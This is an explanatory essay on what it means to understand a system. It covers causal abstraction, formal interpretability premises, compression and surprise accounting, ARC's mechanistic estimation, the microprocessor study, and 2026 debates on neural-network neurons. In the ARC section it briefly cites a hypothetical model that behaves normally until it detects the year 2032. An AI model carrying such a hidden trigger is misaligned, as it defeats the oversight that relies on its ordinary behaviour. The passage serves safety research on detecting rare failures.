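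The same method can work for the ends-first method. No single wire carries its intermediate result, but we can define it by which wire is live below the landing together with the position of the upstairs switch. To set the result to "odd", the electrician connects the supply to wire A below the landing if the upstairs switch is down, and to wire B if it is up. The lamp is then on if the landing switch is down and off if it is up, as the ends-first method predicts. Both methods now count as abstractions of the wiring. But the electrician had to check the upstairs switch before intervening, and so did a step of the calculation that the wiring was supposed to do.

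Most researchers allow only linear recodings, which add up the activity of neurons with fixed weights, and the theorem doesn't apply to these. However, Sutter and colleagues point out that this restriction is an assumption about how networks store information, not part of the definition of causal abstraction. There is also growing evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. With unrestricted recodings, Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm even to language models with random weights.

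This is less of a problem for a theory of understanding than for a theory of computation. Whether a rock runs a program is supposed to depend only on whether a suitable map exists, but a person's understanding depends on the map they use. So h must be what the recipient actually infers, and the recipient must be able to carry out τ unaided. The 2025 definition lacks a formal version of these two restrictions.

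### A user with a vocabulary and limits

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to supplying one. It describes a "bounded formal user" with a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of judging how well each concept applies to a thing, and limited time or computing power. A model is interpretable to this user if it meets three premises.

1. The model and the user agree about the concepts. If a change makes an apple larger in the user's judgement, it must also raise the model's score for "size". By how much doesn't matter, since people use different units too.
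2. The shared concepts settle the output. A change that affects none of them, such as turning the apple upside down, must not affect the output either.
3. The model combines the concepts only in ways that the user can reason about. A rule with a thousand conditions may be perfectly well defined, but nobody can follow it.

To make the third premise exact, Barbiero and colleagues describe a class of functions by the operations that leave them unchanged. Suppose a user can handle only linear functions, whose graphs are straight lines. If we average a linear function's values at c + δ and c − δ, two points on either side of c, we get its value at c. For the function c², the average of (c + δ)² and (c − δ)² is c² + δ², which is larger than c², so the function is outside the class.

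The first premise rules out most of the trivial translations. A guest who looks at the switches can't judge whether they are "bright" until the electrician gives the answer, so "bright" isn't one of the guest's concepts. Similarly, no one has a concept that applies to the first and third states of a warming rock but not to the second. Newman's objection also no longer applies once we specify in advance which relation we mean by "neighbours". The second premise rules out a different failure. If a fuse blows, the lamp goes out although no switch has moved, and a guest whose vocabulary covers only the switches can't explain why.

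The third premise is more or less strict depending on the vocabulary. Suppose a raised switch counts as 1 and a lowered one as 0. A linear function that gives 0 when both switches are down and 1 when either is up alone must give 2 when both are up, but the lamp gives 0. A user who can handle only linear functions therefore can't infer the lamp's state when the two switches are described separately. If the same user already has the concept "an odd number of switches is up", the rule is trivial.

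Real systems can fail these premises, which is some evidence that the premises are not trivial. Barbiero and colleagues made copies of a picture of a digit in increasingly strong red and tested whether three models that process both pictures and text ranked them correctly. All three deviated substantially from the true order, and two could change their answer when the same two pictures swapped places. The researchers also examined Steerling-8B, a language model built around some 33,000 labelled concepts. Its predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of them, which comes close to satisfying the second premise, although 500 concepts are still too many for a person to inspect easily.

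In the same paper's comparison of methods, causal abstraction enforces none of the three premises. The simpler system's variables need not correspond to any concept a person has, and the system can still be far too large to reason about. But the premises don't distinguish between the two methods for the lamp with three switches, since both start from the same concepts and give the same answers. Predicting what happens when an electrician cuts into the wires requires causal abstraction as well as the premises.

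Barbiero and colleagues leave open whether three premises are enough. They also say that once a user's concepts and limits are fixed, we can determine by proof or measurement whether a model fits them, but only studies of people can show which concepts and limits real users have. The mathematical version of the third premise restricts the form of a rule more readily than its length. The linear class, for example, includes weighted sums of 500 concepts as well as sums of two, though few people could use the longer ones.

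## Compression as a measure of understanding

A rule with 500 terms is harder to use than a rule with two, so a theory of understanding needs some way to measure length. Some mathematicians and computer scientists go further and equate understanding with finding a short description. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote in 2006 that "understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!" Queloz and Beckmann (2026) say in *Why We Care About Understanding* that this view is common in AI research and rare among philosophers. It resembles the idea that science explains by unifying, except that its measure is the number of bits, while Friedman counted laws and Kitcher counted patterns of argument.

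### Counting bits

The description length of something is the number of bits (zeros and ones) needed to write it down in a fixed code. A string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 takes a million bits to write out in full. The rule "repeat 01 500000 times" has 22 characters, which take 176 bits at the usual 8 bits per character. If the string were ten times as long, the rule would need only one more character.

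Most strings cannot be generated by a rule much shorter than the string itself, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than 10 bits.

Real data often follow a rule with exceptions. Suppose 10 of the million digits are wrong. It takes 20 bits to pick out one position among a million, so we can list the ten errors in 200 bits, and the rule and the list together take 376. In general, the total is

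L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the length of the model M (here, the rule) and L(D | M) is the length of whatever we must add to recover the data D. The minimum description length principle recommends the model with the smallest total. Building the ten errors into the rule would leave nothing to add, but the rule itself would be longer.

The second term measures how well the model predicts. An outcome to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, a number called its surprise. A fair coin landing heads takes 1 bit, an outcome with probability 3/4 takes about 0.42 bits, and a certain outcome takes none. Good predictors are therefore good compressors. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever uses this to argue that language models come to understand the world. He argues that to predict the end of a detective story, a model must have inferred something about the suspects and their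 lies.

### A little that generates a lot

Students who have just crammed for a logic exam may be able to recite a 20- or 30-step proof that their teacher can't. The teacher remembers some basic facts and rules and can rebuild the proof from them. Wilkenfeld starts from this contrast in *Understanding as Compression*, recalling a fellow student who memorised an entire proof and would have been lost after forgetting a single step.

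On Wilkenfeld's account, one person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that the first can generate more information about it, of a kind useful in that context, from a shorter, accurate description. This takes both the description and the ability to draw information from it. A six-year-old who knows that her father is late because a meeting ran long understands a little about his lateness. Her mother, who has sat through such meetings, understands it better because she can work out much more from the same explanation.

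On this account, the novice who memorised an explanation of rainbows doesn't understand them, since someone who stores every statement separately can't generate any others. The account also allows for degrees of understanding, but it doesn't determine who understands better when one person generates more information and another needs a shorter description.

The length of an explanation depends on the code it is written in. Wilkenfeld replies that the choice of code hardly matters if the language is expressive enough and there are plenty of data, because we can switch languages by adding a dictionary of fixed length. In the stairwell with 20 switches, for example, someone without the word "odd" doesn't have to list half a million combinations. They can say "start with off, and reverse it for each raised switch". That rule takes few bits to state, but thinking of it may be the whole difficulty.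 To measure a particular person's understanding by description length, we therefore have to use the vocabulary that person already uses.

Compression also doesn't show which of two related quantities explains the other. Suppose a surveyor lists the heights and shadow lengths of 1,000 flagpoles when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Every shadow is about 1.73 times as long as its pole is high, so the surveyor can delete either column and save about the same number of bits, even though the heights explain the shadows and not the reverse.

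Wilkenfeld accepts that understanding can run from effects to causes. For example, knowing that the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand started the First World War helps someone understand the assassination, because they can infer that he was important and that foreigners killed him. Wilkenfeld grants, however, that explaining why something happened may require citing its causes. If the surveyor also records experiments in which people lengthened poles or altered shadows, only the rule that predicts the shadow from the pole's height will fit all the results.

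### Kepler and the stenographer

Johannes Kepler reduced Tycho Brahe's two decades of planetary observations to three laws. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand, producing a much shorter book. Both have compressed the same data, but only Kepler has advanced astronomy. Similarly, a zip program can compress a treatise on astronomy without understanding astronomy.

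Wilkenfeld expects such cases to be rare among people, because the tricks that computers use to shorten files are mostly useless to human memory. But if the stenographer, who is a person, memorises the shorthand, they can recite every position that Brahe recorded from a shorter description than someone who memorised the original. On Wilkenfeld's definition, that looks like better understanding. To avoid this result, we have to count positions that nobody has recorded yet among the useful information. Wilkenfeld accepts a similar consequence for a graph of 22 points. If we wanted to understand those points and no others, a complicated curve that fits them closely would give more understanding than a simple curve with errors, even though the simple curve predicts new points better.

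Queloz and Beckmann reply that every compressor exploits some regularity, and that we should ask where that regularity is found. A zip program finds strings that recur and gives shorter codes to common symbols. Researchers have run such a program as a crude predictor that generates noisy data of its own. The regularities it exploits are in the text, such as which letters tend to follow which. The stenographer's shorthand would likewise shorten other books in Brahe's notation, but it can't be used to predict where Venus will be next month.

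It would be too simple to conclude that compressing a notation never brings understanding. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and "if" from a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". Jean Nicod showed in 1917 that one axiom written with this symbol is enough for the logic of such connectives. This is a real discovery about logic, but it makes everyday reasoning harder. Even "A or B" becomes

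(A | A) | (B | B)

where the stroke stands for "not both". The vocabulary has shrunk, so L(M) is smaller, but everything that we write with it has grown, so L(D | M) is larger. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on whether we want to study logic or to use it.

### Why people want few principles

Queloz and Beckmann propose instead that a system understands a domain if and only if it has a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps it to predict and compress data from that domain. They take the idea of a mental model from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 of a representation with a "similar relation-structure" to the thing represented. On this view, compression is only the "representational shadow" of such a model. If I know how the parts of a thing depend on one another, I can predict some facts from others, and I needn't store what I can predict.

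This returns to the structure-preserving map and adds a reason why it should save space. The hardest part of the definition remains unresolved, because counting bits can't determine whether a model is sensitive to the right structure.

A person forming a mental model is in effect trying to make this sum small:

L(D_future | M) + λL(M)

The first term is the surprise of future data. The second is the length of the model, and λ is the weight the person gives to simplicity. Limited memory is one reason to prefer short models, but it requires only that a model be small enough to store and use. Queloz and Beckmann trace the preference for a handful of principles to social life. We often have to decide whether to rely on someone before seeing much of their work, so we ask them to explain something or say what they would do in an unusual case. A doctor with a few clear principles can pass such a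 test in a short conversation. Teaching also favors short models, since a student can learn Kepler's laws in a lesson but not Brahe's tables.

A system that faces no such demands has less reason to keep its model simple. If it is rewarded only for accurate predictions, it will tend towards what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding, in which a model predicts very well but is too complex for anyone to grasp. They place many neural networks and large climate models in this category. Newton's mechanics is their example of elegant understanding, in which a short model predicts well. Historians often have a simple scheme that predicts only modestly, the reverse of opaque understanding.

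The social part of this theory is supported by argument, not experiments, and is hard to refute. One objection is that a chess grandmaster may understand a position without being able to state any principles. Queloz and Beckmann answer that mental models can be tacit and that social pressure is stronger in some fields than in others, but that answer would fit almost any mixture of stated and unstated understanding. Their more useful point is that understanding need not be easy to teach. A system can predict and compress without this property, but an explanation meant for a person needs it.

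### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that looks for ways to check whether AI systems are safe, applies a similar sum to neural networks. Jacob Hilton set it out in 2024, in the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An explanation's score is the sum of two terms, and a lower total is better. The first term counts, in bits, the features of the system that the explanation relies on and that could just as easily have been different. The second measures how surprising the system's behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation.

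These explanations can be heuristic arguments rather than proofs. Proving that a network behaves well requires bounding every way its parts might interact, which Hilton considers unworkable for large networks. In a "heuristic explanation", one assumes no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and revises the explanation when someone points out more. Mathematicians reason like this when they estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which nobody had proved when Hilton wrote.

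Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed into a top half and a bottom half, each with seven gates, and one last gate combines the two results. The gates look random, and the task is to explain why the circuit still outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Its own cost | Remaining surprise | Total |
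|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| the last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

Without an explanation, each output could be true or false, so recording it takes one bit. An OR gate outputs true for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Once we know that the last gate is an OR, each "true" has probability 3/4 and takes only 0.415 bits to record. Specifying that the gate is an OR requires 1 bit, because it could have been an AND.

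Next, we compare the two halves at 15 points, with one bit for each comparison. Exactly one half has a NOT wherever an original input enters a gate, while at every later point either both have one or neither does. This pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree, with a correlation of −0.125 at the last gate, which raises the probability of "true" from 0.75 to about 0.78.

Finally, every AND gate in one half has an OR gate in the same place in the other. These seven pairs add seven more bits and leave nothing to explain. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "not A, or not B", so swapping ANDs with ORs and adding the right NOTs gives a circuit with the opposite output. One half is true whenever the other is false, so an OR gate that combines them always outputs true.

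The third row shows that finding the pattern of the NOT gates, which is most of the work of finding the explanation, lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. So the measure can be a poor guide during the search, even if it correctly picks out the best explanation at the end. In this case, Hilton had chosen the top half at random and then built the bottom half as its negation, and so knew that 23 bits was about as low as the total could go.

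An ordinary compressor could store the circuit's outputs in far fewer than 23 bits, since "always true" describes them all. But that description only restates the fact we wanted to explain. Surprise accounting requires features of the circuit that make the outputs unsurprising, so it comes closer to measuring understanding of why they are always true.

The method also covers memorised facts. If a network has memorised a list, the list is a good enough explanation of its answers unless someone finds a pattern that gives a shorter total description.

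### Estimators with a time budget

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete test, which it describes in *Competing with sampling*. The usual way to estimate how often a network gives a certain output is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting. In the new test, an algorithm called the estimator receives the network's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) and an explanation of their structure. The explanation may be about as long as the network itself. The estimator has about as much computing time as sampling would take, and it passes if its average squared error is no larger than sampling's.

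The estimator must not assume that untried inputs resemble those it has tried. If it tries 100 inputs and the network outputs 1 each time, it may count those 100 cases, but it can't conclude anything about the rest unless the explanation provides a reason. The researchers call such an estimator "mechanistic" and say they have no exact definition of the word.

The time budget changes what an explanation has to contain. Suppose a circuit has 100 yes-or-no inputs, only the first 10 of which matter, and by chance it outputs 1 for 49 percent of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. In surprise accounting, the 1,024 patternless answers would remain as surprise. Under the new test, the explanation should identify the ten inputs that matter, and the estimator can find the 49 percent by trying every combination.

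An explanation could pass the first version of the test by just stating the answer. The Alignment Research Center fixed this by adding a random part to each question, so that the estimator has to answer many questions that the explanation can't list in advance.

Knowing the structure helps most with rare events. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Detecting it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each separately, with about three million runs in all. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

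By late 2025, the researchers could match sampling on several problems with random ingredients, such as estimating how often a randomly chosen logical formula is true. The main result so far came in May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the average outputs of simple layered networks with random weights without running them on any input. The method summarizes all possible inputs by their averages, variances, correlations and some higher-order terms, then calculates how each layer changes this summary.

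Wu and colleagues prove that their method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width (the number of units in each layer), provided the number of layers is fixed and the accuracy target is demanding enough. Their experiments used networks 256 units wide. With two hidden layers (those between input and output), the best versions of the method did about 1,000 times better than sampling, and with four they did 10 to 100 times better. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

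The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports tests on rare events, in which its method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, the method's error was under 30 percent, whereas sampling did worse than guessing zero. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling, which the paper attributes to code that nobody has seriously optimised for the hardware.

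A more basic limitation is that the 2026 experiments don't test whether a good explanation helps. They show that an algorithm can work out a network's average behaviour from its weights, but a network with random weights has learnt nothing, so it has no structure to point out and the explanation given to the estimator is empty. Trained networks are the case that matters, and the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concedes that its researchers do not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example with structure.

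One guess is that explanations of trained networks will be some kind of compression, though probably not the shortest possible. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. By this measure, random strings are the most complex, yet "it's random" covers everything important about such a string. A related measure, sophistication, counts only the part of the description that captures structure and leaves out the part that looks random.

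A short program that captures all the structure may still be useless in practice. One example is AlphaZero, a neural network that learnt board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers used in training determine all its weights, so a short program and a random seed describe it completely. But one would have to train the network again to learn anything from that description. *A Mike's-Eye View* therefore suggests a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

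### Explanations that nobody can read

Under these measures, the best explanation can be far too long for a person to read. The circuit's 23 bits fit into a paragraph, but an explanation about as long as a large language model might contain a trillion numbers. Reading it at one number per second would take about 32,000 years. Such an explanation could still have the lowest total surprise, and an estimator could use it to beat sampling.

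*Competing with sampling* accepts that an explanation "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". The explanation is meant for the estimator, and people would see only the result, such as the probability of a catastrophe. They would then train the network to lower that probability. The paper contrasts this aim with that of almost all other work on interpreting neural networks, which seeks to give humans a partial understanding.

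Paul Christiano, the organisation's executive director, describes the plan in *Returning to ARC* (2026) as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour was, and he gives this less than even odds. He estimates the chance of achieving the most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete at about 10 percent.

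If the plan succeeded, people would have to trust the estimator in exactly the cases where they couldn't check it by sampling. The Alignment Research Center doesn't require the estimator to be able to verify the explanation either. It hopes instead for a guarantee that the whole procedure is accurate on average over the random choices made in training. Such a guarantee could give people good reason to believe that a network was safe, but on Wilkenfeld's account it wouldn't give them an understanding of the network. Someone who only knows which button starts a prediction program understands very little, because the description and the ability to unpack it belong to the program.

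## When a machine's behaviour counts as understood

Anyone who runs a neural network on their own computer can read every number inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that this gives researchers an advantage that physicists and biologists lack. Neural network researchers can measure every part exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly, and change any number to see what happens. Even so, they usually can't say how the network works.

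A full list of a machine's parts and states isn't enough for understanding, partly because it can be very long. For the stairwell lamp, the list has four rows, and the pattern is easy to spot. A simple computer chip from the 1970s has about 3,500 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and goes through about a million cycles a second, so a record of one second contains some 3.5 billion readings. The record also covers only what the chip did. To find out what it would have done with a different program, we have to run the chip again, or a simulation of it, and we then read off the answer rather than infer it ourselves.

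### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that we have to understand an information-processing machine at three levels. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and what steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical material that carries out those steps.

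The stairwell lamp and a modern version of it can match at one level and differ at another. In the modern version, a small controller stores whether the lamp is on and switches it to the opposite state whenever either switch moves.

| Level | Wired lamp | Lamp with a controller |
|---|---|---|
| What it computes, and why | on when an odd number of switches is up, so that a person at either end of the stairs can always change it | the same |
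| By what procedure | one switch picks a wire, and the lamp lights if the other switch touches the same wire | store "on" or "off", and reverse it at every flip |
| In what material | copper wires and metal contacts | a microchip and a relay |

Suppose the power fails while both switches are down, and someone flips one of them. When the power returns, the wired lamp comes on because one switch is up. The controller had no power to register the flip, so its lamp stays off, and from then on it is lit whenever an even number of switches is up. People who know only what the two lamps compute would expect them to behave alike. To predict the difference, they need to know the procedure, but not what the wires are made of.

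Marr compared trying to understand vision from neurons alone to trying to understand flight from feathers alone. In a neural network, the implementation level consists of multiplying large tables of numbers on a computer chip. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers already know essentially all there is to know about this level but lack an understanding of the other two.

### A chip with an answer key

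Neuroscientists also cannot check their analyses of how the brain works against a known answer. Jonas and Kording (*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, 2017) therefore tested standard neuroscience methods on a machine that people understand, the MOS 6502 microprocessor. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, this chip ran the Apple I computer and the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Using a simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors, they treated each transistor as a neuron and each of the three games as a behaviour.

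| Method | What Jonas and Kording did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring analysis | sorted transistors by their connections and positions | groups with similar wiring, some of them concentrated in one region |
| Lesions | removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started | some transistors that only one game needed |
| Tuning curves | compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel drawn | some transistors that responded strongly to particular brightnesses |
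| Correlations | compared the activity of pairs of transistors | weak links between most pairs, though the chip as a whole was strongly coordinated |
| Regional averages | added up the activity in each region, as an electrode in a brain does | rhythms that resemble those of brains |
| Granger causality | tested whether activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another | directions of influence, some of which match the real design |
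| Dimension reduction | summed up the activity of all transistors in a few patterns | patterns that partly match the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory |

The lesions show most clearly how a correct finding can mislead. Removing any one of about 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, removing any one of about as many others stopped none, and fewer than 400 stopped one or two. No transistor on the chip is specific to Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist might take these results to show that some are. As Jonas and Kording explain, a transistor does a small job within something like an adder, a circuit that adds binary numbers. (The simplest adder follows the lamp's rule, since the last digit of a binary sum is 1 if and only if exactly one of the two numbers ends in 1.) If a game needs that job done while it starts up, removing the transistor stops the game. We learn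 little from this about what the transistor does, and the finding probably won't carry over to a fourth game.

The tuning curves have a similar flaw. A transistor's activity can rise and fall with a pixel's brightness without contributing to it, because both depend on some calculation the chip is doing at the time.

An engineer would instead explain the chip in layers. Transistors form logic gates, and gates form adders and the registers that briefly hold numbers. A decoder reads each instruction in a program and activates the parts that carry it out, and Donkey Kong is a long list of such instructions. Someone who knows all this can work out what the chip would do with a program nobody has written yet. None of the analyses led to this layered account, so Jonas and Kording concluded that many of the methods, "when used naïvely", fall short of a meaningful understanding. Most of the findings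 were true, but they were scattered facts about the implementation level and didn't add up to a procedure.

### Was the test fair?

The scientists needed to already know how the chip works, because a test needs known answers to check the results against. Science News called the experiments "rigged" for this reason, which is a weak objection.

A better objection is that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. A chip does most things in strict sequence, timed by a clock, and often fails completely when it loses one part, whereas people lose neurons all the time without noticing. Lesions might therefore reveal more in a brain, where damage is less likely to stop everything at once. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises a doubt about the standard as well as the methods. Engineers can describe a chip module by module and then fit the modules together,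 but nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has this kind of hierarchy. If it doesn't, the methods' failure to find a hierarchy in the chip doesn't prove that they would miss whatever order the brain does have.

One can also object to the choice of behaviours, and the word "naïvely" is a substantial concession to this objection. Starting a game involves thousands of instructions of many kinds. A more careful experimenter would use one program that only adds numbers and another that only moves them around, and would soon find that removing certain transistors disrupts the adding but not the moving. This might well have uncovered the adder. But only someone who already suspected that the chip works by carrying out a small set of simple instructions would try this, and nobody would get that idea from the three games, however much data they collected. The study is good evidence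 that these methods don't produce understanding by themselves, but much weaker evidence that they are useless to people who bring the right hypothesis to them.

### Three standards for neural networks

The chip's designers could tell whether an analysis of it was correct. A neural network learns its procedure in training, so researchers have no design drawings to check an explanation against and must decide for themselves what counts as success. Philosophers and researchers have proposed at least three quite different standards.

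Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks already have explanations. A network's weights and input together imply its output, much as Hempel required, and a long explanation is still an explanation, even if it is harder to understand. They define interpreting as taking one explanation and producing a more understandable one from it. For example, an electrician interprets the wiring for the guest by replacing the account of wires A and B with "the lamp is on when an odd number of switches is up". The new explanation may cover only part of the old one, or only some cases, and it may be an approximation.

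This standard takes the recipient into account, but it is very lenient. "The lamp is on whenever any switch is up" is shorter still and right in three cases out of four, so it could count as an approximate interpretation. Erasmus and colleagues don't define "more understandable" formally either, so their account identifies what kind of thing an interpretation is but provides no way to measure how understandable it is.

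For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, there is something inside the network for an explanation to get right. As a network learns to handle inputs it has never seen, it forms internal structure, and they regard this structure as an implicit explanation of the network's own behaviour. The idealised version, stated in terms of what the network has learnt, is what they call the ur-explanation. An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. In practice, this means that at every layer i, for inputs of the relevant kind,

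sᵢ ≈ xᵢ

where sᵢ is the activity that the explanation implies and xᵢ is the activity that actually occurs. They distinguish this from behavioural faithfulness, which compares only the outputs. Suppose someone explains the wired lamp by saying that the circuit stores "on" or "off" and reverses it at every flip. Before the power cut, this explanation is behaviourally faithful. It isn't explanatorily faithful, because nothing in the wiring stores anything.

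They also require a mechanistic explanation to be:

- model-level, so that it concerns the network itself and not, say, the task or the people who use it;
- ontic, so that it refers to things that are really in the network;
- causal-mechanistic, so that it follows the steps from input to output;
- falsifiable, so that an experiment could show it to be wrong.

A tuning curve from the microprocessor study would fail the third condition because it shows a correlation but no steps. The claim "This is a Donkey Kong transistor" identifies a cause, but it leaves out every step between the transistor and the game.

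A copy of a network could count as a perfectly faithful explanation of it, since it matches the activity at every layer exactly, but it doesn't help anyone understand the network better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise this and add that explanations should compress. They conjecture that a faithful explanation can also be short enough for people to understand. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" holds that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise, and they argue that without this principle, explaining networks by their mechanisms is intractable. If the conjecture is false, we are left with what Queloz and Beckmann call "opaque understanding", in which a model predicts very well but is too complex for anyone to grasp.

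Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues for explaining AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. These are attitudes, such as believing or wanting, towards a proposition, such as that it will rain today, and we use them to explain what other people do. Most work on representations in neural networks looks for concepts, but Chalmers argues that concepts are not enough. If researchers find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents that some group often fails to get loans may be treating this as a fact about the world or as something to bring about.

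Success for Chalmers would be what he calls thought logging, a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and probabilities. In a neural network, the ones active at a given moment would be found in its current activity. Others would be found in the weights, much as a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. To avoid arguments about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers defines these states broadly enough that even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal that it be 70.

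The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 started by assuming that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, and asked how we could work out from them what he believes, desires and means. Donald Davidson, who had set the problem a year earlier, allowed the interpreter only Karl's behaviour, which makes it harder to find a single answer. Someone who takes an umbrella probably expects rain and wants to stay dry, but someone who wanted to get wet and thought that umbrellas attract rain would take one too.

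### Where the standards conflict

Chalmers's thermostat is a convenient test because it is simple enough for all three standards to apply. Inside an old thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools until it touches a contact and turns on the heating. If we replace the strip with a digital sensor, Chalmers's log stays the same, because the device still represents the temperature and has the goal of 70 degrees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would want a new explanation, because the steps that turn on the heating have changed. They would also reject "it wants the room to be at 70 degrees" unless someone could identify the part that represents the 70.

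Suppose someone tells the owner that the heating comes on when the house gets chilly. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher could accept this as an approximate interpretation if the owner understands it better than a diagram. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could not, because it doesn't mention the strip. They could accept a complete physical simulation of the thermostat, which is as faithful as an explanation can be, but Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher could not, because the simulation is no easier to understand than the thermostat.

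The conflict partly reflects a difference in audience. Chalmers says his kind of interpretability is for theorists, and reserves "explainability" for what one tells a patient or a loan applicant. But even theorists studying the same network would disagree about whether they had finished explaining it. A complete account of how a network adds numbers might satisfy Ayonrinde and Jaburi without attributing any beliefs or goals to it. A reliable log of a system's goals would be more useful to anyone worried about what the system will do next, even if nobody knew how the network computed those goals.

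None of the three standards specifies what the recipient must be able to infer. Erasmus and colleagues come closest, because they at least mention the recipient.

### Are neural networks "already clean"?

Researchers disagree about how much of a modern network they understand by any of these standards. The current dispute began in October 2026 with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay by Nick Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire and had earlier helped convince the field of the opposite.

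A neuron in a neural network combines many numbers into one, which we can think of as how strongly it fires. Researchers had found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The standard diagnosis was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated things wherever those things don't interfere. If so, which things share a neuron is close to arbitrary, and researchers have to untangle the network before studying it. They do this by training a second model that splits the network's activity into a larger number of separate features, and they study those instead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly write that neurons are generally not the variables that matter, and that researchers must posit the ones that do, as physicists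 once posited subatomic particles.

Cammarata now thinks that this was a misreading. The combinations arise because neurons branch out from what they already detect. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up also detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Its final behaviour looks like a jumble without that history. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata traces the cat-and-car neuron to a V shape that cats and cars share. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features but the same size and data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99 percent.

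For language models, the figures are preliminary. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two sides separately. In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of these sides have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata admits that the numbers depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. Someone who has the concept "the age of the steamship" will count one job, while someone without it might count three, so the count depends partly on the counter's vocabulary.

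In a technical companion that followed in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This "mixture-of-experts" model sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. When they silenced the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activity at every step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does, and gave the descriptions to another model.

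- It could tell passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
- When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted a simulation of its strong firings based on the description, they undid 73 percent of the damage that such a simulation could possibly undo.
- It could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

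This is much better evidence than a persuasive label, because it tests whether a recipient can draw correct inferences from the description. However, the recipient was a model, not a person. Telling a passage about Colorado from random text is also easier than telling it from a passage about Utah. The simulation is the harder test, so a good result there is more impressive. Tigges and colleagues also traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, so there is more reason to call their descriptions causal than the tuning curves of the microprocessor study.

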